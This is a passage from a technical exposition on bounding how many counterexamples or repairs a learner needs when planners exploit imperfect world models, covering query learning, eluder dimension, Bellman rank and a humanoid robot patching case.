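No rule can do much better against every symmetric source. To prove the lower bound, Braverman and colleagues pick the target at random from the $2^d$ leaves of a mistake tree of depth $d$. The source returns the input at which the paths of the model and the target first separate. Whatever model the learner submits, the paths separate at the root with probability 1/2, one level lower with probability 1/4, and so on. Each submission therefore moves the learner down the tree by at most two levels on average, so the learner needs at least $d/2$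 submissions.

### Why the class has to be finite

Suppose the row of lockers never ends, so there is no last locker to start with, and the source still checks the lockers in numerical order. If the simulator names a locker below the parcel's, the report shows only that the named locker is empty. If it names one above, the report reveals where the parcel is. The learner therefore wins a round if its number is at least as large as the opponent's.

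A learner who knew the opponent's probabilities could name a number large enough to win 99.9% of the time. But if the learner has to commit to its probabilities first, the opponent can name a large enough number instead. The order of play now matters, so the minimax theorem fails, and no uniform bound exists even though the dimension is still 1.

Random checks don't help either. Suppose people check locker 1 half the time, locker 2 a quarter of the time, locker 3 an eighth, and so on. If the simulator names locker 1 and the parcel is in locker 20, the report has about a one in 524,000 chance of revealing the parcel. Builders who work through the lockers in order will receive about 18 reports on average before they find the parcel, and a parcel further along takes more reports.

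With only 20 lockers, builders who know these probabilities can start by naming locker 20. If they are wrong, the report reveals the parcel at least two times out of three. If they don't know the probabilities, they have no reason to start there. Braverman and colleagues leave the case of an unknown source mostly open, but they cite a result for random counterexamples from an unknown distribution. In that setting, an improper learner can reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$ with a number of queries that grows only as a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

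### Random counterexamples

Researchers studied random counterexamples before the general symmetric case. *The Power of Random Counterexamples* (Angluin and Dohrn, 2017) assumes that the learner knows the distribution from which the teacher draws counterexamples. It gives a proper rule, Max-Min, that identifies any target among $n$ candidates with at most $\log_2 n$ queries on average.

Chase, Freitag and Reyzin (2023), in *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression*, replaced the number of candidates with the Littlestone dimension, $d$. Their rule submits the candidate whose report guarantees the largest average drop in dimension, whatever the target is. They proved that this drop is always at least one half, so $2d$ queries are enough on average. For the 100 lockers this gives 2 queries, whereas $\log_2 100$ is about 6.6.

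*Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples* (Bhatia, 2018) gives a simpler rule. The learner computes the majority vote and submits the surviving candidate that agrees with it most often. Each report then eliminates at least a quarter of the candidates on average, which gives a limit of $\log_{4/3} n$, or 16 for the lockers. If the target comes from a known distribution over the candidates, the learner can instead draw its next model from that distribution, restricted to the survivors. The average number of reports is again on the order of $\log n$.

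Bhatia also has a result for teams that submit whichever candidate fits the reports. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, such a team reaches a model with an error rate below $\varepsilon$ after on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \ln \frac{n}{\delta}$$

random counterexamples. Consider the simulator with three unknown 16-bit parameters, which has $2^{48}$ candidates. For an error rate of 1% and a failure probability of 5%, the formula gives about 3,600, ignoring a constant factor. The general limit for refitting against an adversary is $2^{48} - 1$. As with thresholds, though, a low error rate on random inputs doesn't rule out further exploits.

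For infinite classes, Chase and colleagues restore a bound by making the target random too. If the class is countable and both distributions are known, the average number of queries is on the order of $d$, apart from logarithmic factors. The learner starts with a finite set of candidates that contains the target with high probability, runs the finite rule on that set for a limited number of steps, and moves to a larger set if that fails. This works for the endless row of lockers because the parcel is unlikely to be very far along.

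### A planner is not a symmetric source

Braverman and colleagues don't discuss planners, but their definition of symmetry is easy to apply to one. If the simulator places the parcel in locker 7 and it is really in locker 12, a planner that maximises predicted return sends the robot to locker 7, and the report is that locker 7 is empty. If the simulator places the parcel in locker 12 and it is really in locker 7, the planner sends the robot to locker 12. The planner's choice depends on which candidate is the model, so it is not symmetric and the $2d$ bound doesn't cover it.

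In this class, the planner behaves exactly like the adversary in the table. It goes where the current model predicts the reward and finds nothing there, which eliminates only that model. A proper learner may therefore need 99 repairs, whatever order it guesses in. If the parcel is equally likely to be in any locker, it needs 49.5 repairs on average.

Random checks need fewer than two repairs on average, but they don't save much work. Only two of the 100 lockers can expose the error, so a tester who picks lockers at random opens an average of 50 for each report. Random checks are better mainly when testing takes little extra effort, for example because thousands of users are already running the system.

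A bound holds even if only a small fraction of the reports are symmetric. Suppose each report comes from random checks with probability 1/10, independently of everything else, and otherwise from the planner. If the learner uses the rule from the minimax proof, each report lowers the dimension with probability at least 1/20, and the planner's reports can't raise it. The same calculation as before then gives at most $20d$ counterexamples on average, or 20 for the lockers.

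In some classes the asymmetry does no harm. If builders always submit the midpoint of the remaining range of the gripper's 1,024 margins, they need at most 10 repairs, no matter who picks the loads.

*Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) notes that a counterexample shows a hypothesis to be either too restrictive or too general. Angluin defined a separate query for each kind of error. A subset query returns only cases that the hypothesis wrongly includes, and a superset query returns only cases that it wrongly leaves out. She showed that when the target is a set with one element, subset queries can take as many attempts as equivalence queries, while a single counterexample to a superset query reveals the target.

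A planner's exploits resemble the answers to subset queries, because each one is a success that the model predicts but the real system doesn't produce. The planner doesn't search for the opposite kind of error, such as a parcel in locker 12 when the simulator represents that locker as empty. The robot may still encounter such an error while following a plan that looked best for other reasons, but it then does better than predicted, and people may not check the log.

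### Reports that leave out the right answer

So far, every report of an exploit has included the correct answer. Often the only feedback is that the model was wrong, for example when a user flags a chatbot's reply without writing a better one. Learning theorists call this bandit feedback. It gives less information than the correct answer only if there are more than two possible answers.

Suppose the builders are unsure only where the robot ends up after one move, and there are nine possible cells. One report that gives the correct cell settles the question, but if each report only rules out one cell, the builders may need eight reports.

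For a class of dimension $d$ with $k$ possible answers, Braverman and colleagues proved that a proper learner facing a symmetric source needs on the order of

$$d\,k \log k$$

unlabeled reports on average. The learner can't discard candidates as before, since it doesn't know which answer was right. Instead it keeps a separate version space for every possible sequence of correct answers and gives each one a weight. After a report, it lowers the weight of the version spaces that predicted the rejected answer and raises the weight of those that predicted another. One of these version spaces belongs to the true sequence. With each report, either its dimension falls, which can happen at most $d$ times, or its weight tends to grow, which can't go on for long before the dimension has to fall again.

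For some classes, no learner can avoid the factor $k \log k$. In the example that Braverman and colleagues use, each input is a list of $d$ numbers, and the output is a weighted sum of them, reduced to its remainder after division by a prime $p$. The weights are unknown. With $d = 3$ and $p = 11$ there are 1,330 candidates. A labeled report leaves about one candidate in 11, so about three reports are enough. An unlabeled report eliminates only about one in 11, and it takes roughly

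$$\frac{\ln 1330}{\ln(11/10)} \approx 75$$

of them to isolate the target. The guaranteed limit is much higher, because the proof has a constant factor of 120, which brings the bound to about 9,500.

For a robot, whether a report includes the correct outcome often depends on what the log records. A log of the full state includes it, but a camera that shows only that the robot isn't in the predicted cell gives an unlabeled report. If the builders know only that the mission failed, they can't even tell which transition the model got wrong.

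### Counterexamples in program synthesis

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis uses the same kind of loop to write programs automatically. A learner proposes a program that fits all the examples so far, and a verifier looks for an input on which the program violates its specification. If the verifier finds one, the learner adds it to the examples and tries again. The search for Lyapunov functions works this way too.

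The verifier is software, so engineers can choose what kind of counterexample it returns. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, asked whether this choice affects which programs the learner can find. They model a program as the set of inputs it accepts. The verifier reports only inputs that the candidate wrongly accepts, while a separate stream supplies inputs that the target accepts. The classes of programs are infinite, and the learner succeeds if it eventually settles on the right program, even if it never gets confirmation that the program is right.

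Jha and Seshia proved that a learner can identify exactly the same classes from arbitrary counterexamples as from smallest ones. Suppose the verifier returns the input 40. For each smaller input that the candidate accepts, the learner can submit a program that accepts only that input. The verifier returns a counterexample exactly when that input should be rejected, so the learner can find the smallest counterexample even if the verifier doesn't pick it.

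This can take up to 40 extra queries, so the result doesn't show that the two kinds of counterexample are equally fast. In the locker example, checking in numerical order cuts the worst case from 99 reports to one. Short counterexamples also save work in automata learning. According to *Learning Deterministic One-Counter Automata in Polynomial Time* (2025), the running time of L* normally depends on the length of the longest counterexample, but with minimal counterexamples it is polynomial in the size of the target automaton alone.

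Restricting the verifier changes what the learner can find. If the verifier returns only counterexamples below a fixed size, the learner can't distinguish candidates that differ only on larger inputs. Jha and Seshia also study history-bounded counterexamples, which must be smaller than some input the target is already known to accept. The idea comes from engineers who simulate a system only for as long as its known correct runs last.

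This can fail when the gripper's margin could be either a whole number of grams or unlimited. Every load the gripper drops is heavier than every load it holds, so a history-bounded verifier never reports anything. The learner sees only successful lifts, and no finite number of them can distinguish a large margin from an unlimited one. With arbitrary counterexamples, the learner can start by guessing that the margin is unlimited and revise the guess at the first drop. Jha and Seshia's example leaves out the unlimited gripper, but the argument fails without it, because the learner could always submit the heaviest load held so far and would end up with the right margin.

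If the learner can store every example, history-bounded counterexamples are strictly weaker than arbitrary ones. But Jha and Seshia found classes that a learner with limited memory can identify only with history-bounded counterexamples. Such a learner can use the verifier's restriction to recover examples it has forgotten. It submits programs that each accept a single input it knows to be wrong. The verifier returns a counterexample only if that input is smaller than some earlier accepted example, so its answers show how large the earlier examples were. The learner can then find those examples by testing the smaller inputs one by one.

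### Reports chosen to help

A colleague who knows the real system might pick the most informative failure to report. The teaching dimension measures how few examples such a helper needs. For each target, one finds the smallest set of correctly labeled examples that no other candidate fits. The teaching dimension is the size of this set for the hardest target:

$$\mathrm{TD}(H) = \max_{c \in H}\; \min\{\,|T| : c \text{ is the only candidate in } H \text{ that fits } T\,\}.$$

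For the lockers, one example is enough, because the locker with the parcel identifies the target. For the gripper's 1,024 margins, two are enough: the heaviest load held and the lightest one dropped. The Littlestone dimension there is 10, so a helpful colleague can save the builders most of the work.

Jha and Seshia proved that, for some target in a finite class, a synthesis loop needs at least $\mathrm{TD}(H)$ examples. Their proof assumes that the examples alone identify the target, but they don't always have to. Suppose that at most one of 1,024 floor tiles is weak. Proving by examples that none is weak requires testing all 1,024, so the teaching dimension is 1,024. But builders who first submit the simulator in which every tile holds need no examples if the teacher accepts it, and one if the teacher rejects it. The lower bound therefore applies to loops that can't learn anything from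 an acceptance.

*Teaching via Best-Case Counterexamples in the Learning-with-Equivalence-Queries Paradigm* (Kumar, Chen and Singla, 2021) studies a helper who must answer each submitted model with a counterexample. If the learner has no preference among the candidates that fit, the number of counterexamples needed equals the teaching dimension. If the learner always submits the highest-ranked candidate in a fixed order, the number can be much smaller, as with the floor. The paper compares four sources of counterexamples on three classes. In the table, the first three numeric columns show lower bounds on the rate of growth, and the last gives the exact number for a suitable order.

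| What the builders don't know | "Wrong" and nothing else | Worst-case reports | Random reports | Best-case reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of $m$ measurements has a cut-off, and at which of $n + 1$ levels | $m(n+1)$ | $m + \log(n+1)$ | $\log m$ | 1 |
| Which of $n$ properties an object must have to be held | $2^n$ | $n$ | $n$ | 1 |
| Lower and upper limits for each of $m$ measurements, with $n$ levels | $(n(n+1))^m$ | $m \log(n+1)$ | $m$ | 2 |

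If the builders learn only that the submitted model is wrong, and not which input it fails on, they can eliminate only that model and may have to try nearly every model in the class.

For the class with $n$ properties, one report can be enough. The builders prefer the candidate with the most requirements, so they start with a simulator in which the gripper holds an object only if it has all $n$ properties. The helper then reports that the gripper holds an object with exactly the required properties. This rules out every other requirement, so the longest list of requirements that still fits is the correct one.

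A planner would never produce that report. The simulator predicts that the gripper will drop the object, so the robot leaves it on the shelf.

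## Counting a planner's exploits in a model of dynamics

Most of the classes so far gave yes-or-no answers, whereas a world model predicts a next state. More possible answers don't necessarily require more repairs. Suppose a deterministic system has 100 states and 4 actions, and the builders don't know where any action leads. Their model is a table with 400 entries, each naming one of the 100 states. Like the borders in the gridworld, each entry needs at most one correction, so the system can produce at most 400 counterexamples. An adversary can force all 400 by testing each entry once and reporting any next state except the predicted one.

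The halving bound is much higher. There are $100^{400}$ possible tables, so it allows

$$\log_2 100^{400} = 400 \log_2 100 \approx 2{,}658$$

counterexamples. The halving argument assumes only that each counterexample eliminates half of the candidates, but a corrected entry eliminates 99% of them.

Knowing how the entries are related lowers the limit further. If the 100 states form a circle, and each action moves the robot the same number of places wherever it starts, the builders need only one counterexample per action, so the limit falls from 400 to 4.

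### Following a single trajectory

Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2024), in *The Complexity of Sequential Prediction in Dynamical Systems*, study a system that runs by itself. An adversary picks the start state $x_0$ and a rule $f$ from a known class $F$, and the system follows $x_{t+1} = f(x_t)$. At each step the learner predicts the next state and then sees it. The state it sees becomes the next input, so the adversary can't choose the inputs freely as it can in Littlestone's game.

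Here, each node of a mistake tree carries a state, and its two children carry possible next states. The class $F$ shatters the tree if, for every path, some rule in $F$ produces all the states along it. A node counts as a fork only if its two children carry different states. The branching factor of a tree is the smallest number of forks on any path, and the evolution complexity $C_T(F)$ is the largest branching factor of any shattered tree of depth $T$. Raman and colleagues proved that $C_T(F)$ equals the best possible mistake bound over $T$ steps for a deterministic learner, and that a learner who makes random choices can at best halve that bound.

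For linear systems, the mistake bound has a short proof. Let the state be a list of $n$ whole numbers and let $f(x) = Wx$, where $W$ is an unknown matrix of whole numbers with rank at most $r < n$. If the current state is a linear combination of earlier states, the next state is the same combination of their successors, and the learner can compute it. The learner can therefore be wrong only when the current state is linearly independent of all earlier ones. This can happen once at the start state and at most $r$ times afterwards, because every later state is an output of $W$, and at most $r$ outputs of $W$ can be linearly independent. The learner therefore makes at most $r + 1$ mistakes. Raman and colleagues also showed that an adversary can force this many.

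An adversary who could choose every input could force $n$ mistakes, even for matrices of rank 1, by presenting $n$ independent states one after another. With $n = 50$ and $r = 3$, that is 50 mistakes, compared with the 4 that a trajectory allows.

In a network of $n$ switches where each new setting is a sum of old settings modulo 2, the limit on mistakes along a trajectory is $n$. With 20 switches, the network has about a million states, but the limit is only 20 mistakes. If a switch instead turns on whenever at least one of the switches connected to it is on, the limit is between $n$ and $n^2$.

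Thresholds show how much the two games can differ. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the next state is 1 if the current one is at least $a$, and 0 otherwise. The Littlestone dimension is infinite, as it is for the catch distance. But after one step the system is at 0 or 1 and stays there, so the learner makes at most one mistake.

In Littlestone's game, the worst-case number of mistakes is either constant or equal to the number of trials. A trajectory can also produce rates in between, and Raman and colleagues built systems that do. In one version, a counter rises by one at each step, and its sign is unpredictable only after certain values. If those values are the powers of two, an adversary can force 10 mistakes in 1,000 steps and 20 in a million, and the total has no limit. If there are only finitely many such values, the total is limited. In general, a constant limit exists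 exactly when the branching dimension is finite, meaning that a single number bounds the branching factor of every shattered tree, however deep.

A planner has more freedom than these systems allow, because it chooses the actions and can try a different plan after each reset. In the table with 100 states, one run under a fixed policy can reveal at most 100 wrong entries, since it uses only one action in each state. A planner that keeps changing its policy can reach the other 300. The planner still has less freedom than Littlestone's adversary, because it can test only states the real system can reach. The Littlestone dimension is therefore a valid upper limit for a planner, which can exceed a limit derived for one trajectory.

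### When one failure refutes nothing

Suppose the robot's wheels sometimes slip. The simulator predicts that a move east succeeds nine times out of ten, and the robot stays where it is. The simulator may still be right, and so may a candidate that predicts success half the time, because the run rules out only the candidates in which the wheels never slip. The builders can no longer count eliminated candidates, so they have to repeat the move and estimate how often it succeeds.

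If a move has only two possible outcomes, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of visits $m$ that is enough to estimate the probability of success to within $\alpha$, except with probability $\delta$:

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\alpha^2}.$$

To be 95% sure of all 400 entries at once, the builders can set $\delta = 0.05/400$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, they need 485 visits per entry. If a move can end in any of the 100 states, they need an accurate probability for every set of next states. The largest error over all such sets is the total variation distance between the estimated and the true distribution. There are $2^{100}$ sets, and the same inequality then gives

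$$m \ge \frac{100 \ln 2 + \ln(400/0.05)}{2\alpha^2},$$

or 3,916 visits per entry.

Even this may not be accurate enough for planning, because errors add up along a plan. At each step, the probability that the model and the real system are in different states can grow by $\alpha$. Over ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the predicted return can be off by up to $(0 + 1 + \dots + 9)\,\alpha = 45\alpha$. To keep this error within 1 point, the builders need $\alpha = 1/45$ and about 79,000 visits per entry.

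R-max, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, turns such visit counts into a patching loop. It treats a state-action pair as unknown until the robot has tried it $m$ times. In the model, every unknown pair leads to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever, so the planner heads for unknown pairs whenever it can reach them, and usually finds less reward than the model predicted. After $m$ visits, the builders replace the imaginary transition with the observed frequencies. If the best plan is unlikely to reach an unknown pair, the model is accurate along that plan, and the plan is close to optimal.

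The table still needs at most 400 repairs, but each now takes $m$ visits. With $m = 3{,}916$, the robot may have to try unknown pairs about 1.6 million times. A cleverer algorithm can't avoid most of this repetition. Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016) proved in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* that for systems with $M$ states, $K$ actions and runs of $H$ steps, with the total reward of a run scaled to at most 1, a learner needs on the order of $MKH/\varepsilon^2$ runs to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 400,000 runs, ignoring a constant factor.

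R-max depends on tracking which of its predictions are reliable. The "knows what it knows" (KWIK) framework makes this a requirement. Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, list it beside mistake bounds as a standard way to measure a learner. For each input, a KWIK learner either makes a prediction or answers "I don't know" and then sees an outcome. With high probability, every prediction must be within a set tolerance of the truth, and the KWIK bound limits the number of "I don't know" answers. For the random table, the limit is $400m$.

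This rule can force a learner to answer "I don't know" many times, even without randomness. An improper learner makes at most one mistake on the keypad with 10,000 codes. A KWIK learner must not risk that mistake, so it may have to answer "I don't know" for 9,999 codes.

### Models that allow several outcomes

Builders may also have no sensible probabilities to estimate. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, gives the example of a car whose driver may do anything. Physics limits where the car can be a moment later but doesn't determine what the driver will choose. Each candidate $h$ therefore gives a set $h(x)$ of possible outcomes for an input $x$. The learner also predicts a set, $P$. If the true candidate is $h^*$ and the outcome is $y$, the prediction is correct when

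$$y \in P \subseteq h^*(x).$$

A learner is overconfident if its predicted set leaves out the outcome that occurs, and underconfident if the set includes an outcome that the true candidate rules out. If underconfidence didn't count as a mistake, the learner could always predict that anything may happen without ever being wrong. But the builders can't see an underconfident mistake in the log, because the observed outcome is in the predicted set.

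Kosoy proved that when the set of possible outcomes is finite, the best guarantee on the number of mistakes over $N$ predictions is constant, roughly proportional to $\sqrt{N}$, or equal to $N$. The square root arises, for example, with an endless row of hooks, where one hook always holds its load and each of the others may hold it or drop it. The adversary tests the first hook up to $\sqrt N$ times and keeps the load up as long as the learner predicts that the hook may hold or drop it. If the learner predicts this every time, the hook can turn out to be the reliable one, which makes all $\sqrt N$ predictions mistakes. If the learner ever predicts that the hook must hold, the adversary lets the load fall and moves on to the next hook. After $\sqrt N$ hooks, the learner has again made $\sqrt N$ mistakes, which is 1,000 for a million predictions.

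If the builders learned the whole set of possible outcomes after each test, they would make at most one mistake. Without that information, the limit for a finite number of hooks $n$ is $n - 1$, so 1,024 hooks allow 1,023 mistakes if the game is long enough. Unlike the ordinary game, this one has no general bound of the order of $\log_2 |H|$.

Kosoy also showed that this setting includes the apple tasting problem, in which the learner finds out the right answer only after predicting "yes". A planner that attempts only what the model predicts will work gets similar feedback. Missed opportunities count as mistakes in apple tasting, but not as exploits.

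### How often a refitted model can be wrong

Large and continuous systems have too many states to visit one by one, so the builders have to use what they learn at one state to predict others. The eluder dimension measures how well this can work. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes it as the number of times a new decision can surprise a learner whose model fits all the earlier ones.

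Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, use the following definition. Take a target $f^*$ and a sequence of inputs and candidates $(x_1, f_1), \dots, (x_m, f_m)$ such that, for every $i$,

$$|f_i(x_i) - f^*(x_i)| > \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{j<i} \bigl(f_i(x_j) - f^*(x_j)\bigr)^2 \le \varepsilon^2.$$

The eluder dimension at precision $\varepsilon$ is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which each input has a candidate that is nearly right on all the earlier inputs but wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ on that one. The sequence can be for any target and can use $\varepsilon$ or any coarser precision.

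A patching loop produces such a sequence. Let $f_i$ be the model that the builders submit before the $i$-th error larger than $\varepsilon$, and let $x_i$ be the input on which the error occurs. If every refit keeps its total squared error on the earlier inputs to at most $\varepsilon^2$, both conditions hold, so the number of errors larger than $\varepsilon$ is at most the eluder dimension. The builders don't need to take a vote, and the refits don't have to reproduce the old data exactly.

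If outputs are either right or wrong and refits are exact, the eluder dimension is also the largest number of counterexamples that an adversary can force on builders who submit an arbitrary refit each time. For the examples so far, this gives:

| Model class | Littlestone dimension | Eluder dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Room with 12 unknown borders | 12 | 12 |
| Table of 100 states and 4 actions | 400 | 400 |
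| Gripper with 1,024 possible margins | 10 | 1,023 |
| Keypad with 10,000 codes | 1 | 9,999 |

When answers are yes or no, refitting can lack a uniform bound in only two ways, which the gripper and the keypad illustrate. The gripper's class contains a long chain of thresholds, and the keypad's contains a large star, meaning a target and many other candidates that each differ from it on a separate input. Li and colleagues proved that the eluder dimension is finite exactly when chain length and star size are both bounded.

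For continuous predictions, Osband and Van Roy bounded the eluder dimension of several common classes. If the prediction is a weighted sum of $p$ known features, the bound is of order $p$, apart from a logarithmic factor. With 10 features, weight and feature vectors of length at most 1, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is about 338. For quadratic functions of the features, it is of order $p^2$.

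In a noisy system, even the true model doesn't match the data. The builders can then keep a confidence set of all models close to the best fit on past inputs, with a total squared distance of at most $\beta$. The width of this set at an input is the largest disagreement between two of its members. As long as the set contains the true model, no member can be wrong by more than the width. Osband and Van Roy proved that the width exceeds $\varepsilon$ at most

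$$\left(\frac{4\beta}{\varepsilon^2} + \tau\right) d_E(\varepsilon)$$

times, where $d_E(\varepsilon)$ is the eluder dimension and $\tau$ is the number of steps in a run. The term $\tau$ appears because the builders update the model only between runs. With $\beta = 1$, $\tau = 10$ and the 10 features above, the limit rises from 338 to about 138,000.

The eluder dimension can be much larger for neural networks. Li and colleagues showed that it can grow exponentially with the number of inputs even for a single neuron of the common ReLU type, which outputs zero for all inputs below a cut-off. High-dimensional space contains exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. A neuron can respond to one of them and output zero on all the others, so the class resembles a keypad with exponentially many codes. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision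 Making* calls the eluder dimension too pessimistic for this class, because a different algorithm can do better.

### Optimistic planners that refute their own models

The eluder dimension covers errors anywhere in the model, including many that a planner would never meet. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, count only the failures of the planner's own choices. Their loop has four steps:

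1. From all surviving models, the learner picks the one with the highest predicted return and computes its best policy.
2. The robot runs this policy many times.
3. If the average return is close to the prediction, the loop stops and the builders keep the policy.
4. Otherwise, the learner finds a time step at which the model was wrong. It eliminates every model that mispredicts what happens at that step in the states this policy reaches, and returns to step 1.

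The true model survives, apart from a small chance of sampling error. When the loop stops, no surviving model predicts a higher return than the robot has achieved, so the policy must be close to the best possible. The gridworld's builders had no such assurance and settled for the detour over the top row. An optimistic learner would have started by assuming there were no walls, hit the real one, and found the shorter route through the middle row on its second attempt.

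Jiang and colleagues had earlier designed a similar loop for value functions, which predict the total future reward without predicting the next state. The two loops have the same kind of limit, and without noise its proof is short. A model's Bellman error in a state is the value it predicts there, minus the reward that follows and the value it predicts for the next state. Let $E_h(M', M)$ be the average Bellman error of model $M$ at time step $h$, in the states that the best policy of model $M'$ reaches. If a run has $H$ steps, the predicted return of $M$'s own policy exceeds the real one by

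$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} E_h(M, M).$$

An exploit therefore means $E_h(M, M)$ is nonzero for some $h$. The learner then eliminates every model whose entry in the row of $M$ is nonzero.

Suppose a later model $M'$ fails at the same time step. It survived the earlier eliminations, so all the earlier rows have a zero in its column. Its own row has a nonzero entry there, so that row can't be a linear combination of the earlier ones. If each matrix $E_h$ has rank at most $R$, there can be at most $R$ failures at each time step and $HR$ in total. Jiang and colleagues call $R$ the Bellman rank.

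This rank can be small even if the robot sees an enormous number of states. Suppose the robot moves among nine cells and sees only camera images, and the value functions depend only on the current image. The Bellman rank is then at most 9, however many images are possible. For runs of ten moves, an optimistic planner can produce at most 90 failed policies.

Sampling noise raises this number. Sun and colleagues limit the number of rounds to

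$$\frac{H W \log(\beta/2\phi)}{\log(5/3)}, \qquad \phi = \frac{\kappa\varepsilon}{48H\sqrt{W}},$$

where $W$ is the witness rank, $\beta$ limits the size of the numbers when the matrix is written as a product of two smaller ones, and $\kappa$ is a constant between 0 and 1. For the nine cells one can take $W = 9$, $\beta = 6$ and $\kappa = 1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a total reward of at most 1, the limit is about 1,880 rounds. Each round also takes many runs, on the order of $H^2KW/(\kappa\varepsilon)^2$. With four actions this is 360,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

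The witness rank uses a second matrix, whose entries measure the difference between predicted and real next states directly. These entries are at least as large as the Bellman errors, because a model can predict the wrong next state and still get the value right. The witness rank is the smallest rank of any matrix whose entries lie between $\kappa$ times the Bellman errors and these larger errors. It never exceeds the Bellman rank and can be exponentially smaller.

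Sun and colleagues' main example is a system whose state consists of many variables, each of which depends on only a few others. Suppose a warehouse has 20 switches, and each one's next setting depends on the action and on two known switches. The warehouse has about a million states, but each pair of switches has only four combinations of settings, which makes 80 across the 20 pairs. If the robot takes a random action at the step under test, the probabilities of these combinations determine a policy's entire row. The rank is therefore at most 80, and without noise a ten-step task allows at most 800 failed policies. Sun and colleagues also proved that on some systems of this kind, any learner that works only with value functions or policies needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with $H$.

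Without such structure, the number of failures can be exponential even for a learner with a model. On the keypad, each policy types one code and tests only the candidate that predicts this code will work, so the matrix has a rank of about 10,000. Both loops also assume that the class contains the true model. The learner must search all surviving models for the highest predicted return, and neither paper gives an efficient way to do this.

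### Models that rank policies in the wrong order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* seems to contradict any finite limit on exploits, because it proves that nearly every wrong model is exploitable. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the real system $T$, and $J_M(\pi)$ its expected return in the model $M$. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

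$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_M(\pi') > J_M(\pi).$$

The theorem covers systems with finitely many states and policies that choose actions at random. If the action probabilities can vary freely within some range, however small, the model and reality form an exploitable pair unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This holds even if the planner is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

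The proof compares the direction of small policy change that raises the return fastest in the model with the direction that raises it fastest in reality. If the two directions differ at any policy, some small change to that policy raises the return in the model but lowers it in reality, so the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If the directions agree everywhere, policies have the same ranking in both.

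This result is about one fixed model, while a mistake bound covers a sequence of repaired models. In the deterministic table, every model before the last repair may be exploitable, but there are still at most 400 counterexamples. After the last repair, the model equals the real system and the theorem no longer applies. So exploitability gives the builders a reason to expect more repairs, but it doesn't determine how many.

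The definition also differs from the one used to count repairs. A reversal between two mediocre policies makes a model exploitable, but a planner that runs only the best policy will never reveal it. Conversely, a model that overestimates every return by the same amount still ranks all policies correctly, so the planner chooses the best policy, but the robot falls short of the predicted return.

Since small reversals may not matter, the same paper also defines a relaxed version. A pair is $\varepsilon$-exploitable if the model and reality prefer opposite policies, each by more than $\varepsilon$. Future rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so the effective planning horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the pair can't be $\varepsilon$-exploitable if this horizon is at most

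$$H(\varepsilon, \alpha) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\alpha}}{2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest total variation distance between the predicted and the real next state, over all states and actions. No longer horizon is safe for every pair with this $\alpha$.

For $\varepsilon = 1$ the formula simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\alpha}$. In the random table, 3,916 visits per entry give $\alpha = 0.1$, which makes a horizon of about 4 steps safe. To reach 11 steps, the builders need $\alpha = 0.01$, which takes 100 times as many visits.

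In a deterministic system, the safe horizon is a poor measure of how far the repairs have progressed. A single wrong entry makes $\alpha$ equal to 1, and the formula then gives a horizon of $1 + \varepsilon$, or 2 steps for $\varepsilon = 1$. The guaranteed horizon is therefore the same after 399 of 400 repairs as it was before the first.

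## Judging a patching loop that is already running

Teams that patch a neural network can rarely compute any of the dimensions these bounds depend on. They have to decide whether another round is worthwhile using a log of failures and a success rate. Several teams have published such records.

### Seven rounds on a humanoid robot

Amigo and colleagues wanted a Unitree G1 humanoid to lift a box by its handle. They first trained their world model on 16.5 hours of "play", in which the robot moved about and touched things without a set task. A policy trained inside this model then found ways to earn reward that wouldn't work in reality. In one case, the hand moved into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and pulled the box in with what they call an "invisible force".

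After each round of running such policies on the real robot, the team went back to the model trained on the play data and finetuned it for 3,000 updates on the play data plus all the exploit data collected so far.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of data added | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.43 |

The final policy lifted the box in 8 of 10 real trials.

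The hours added peak in round five and then shrink, but this doesn't show that the loop is running out of exploits. The hours measure how long the team ran the robot, and a single exploit can fill an hour of recording while five different errors can show up in half a minute. To tell whether the loop is slowing down, the team would need to count the distinct wrong predictions in each round, using the same search effort every time.

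There is better evidence that the repairs fixed the intended errors. Amigo and colleagues compare the model's predictions before and after patching, and in the later predictions the box no longer jumps or drifts into the hand.

The success rate is harder to interpret. With 8 successes in 10 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 44% to 97%. A policy that imitated demonstrations, and so had no world model to exploit, succeeded 7 times out of 10. A policy trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in the same kind of world model and with the same reward model succeeded once. PPO may have exploited errors that the other method missed, or it may have learned badly. In either case, the success rate depends on both the world model and the optimiser.

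### A second round that helped only one model

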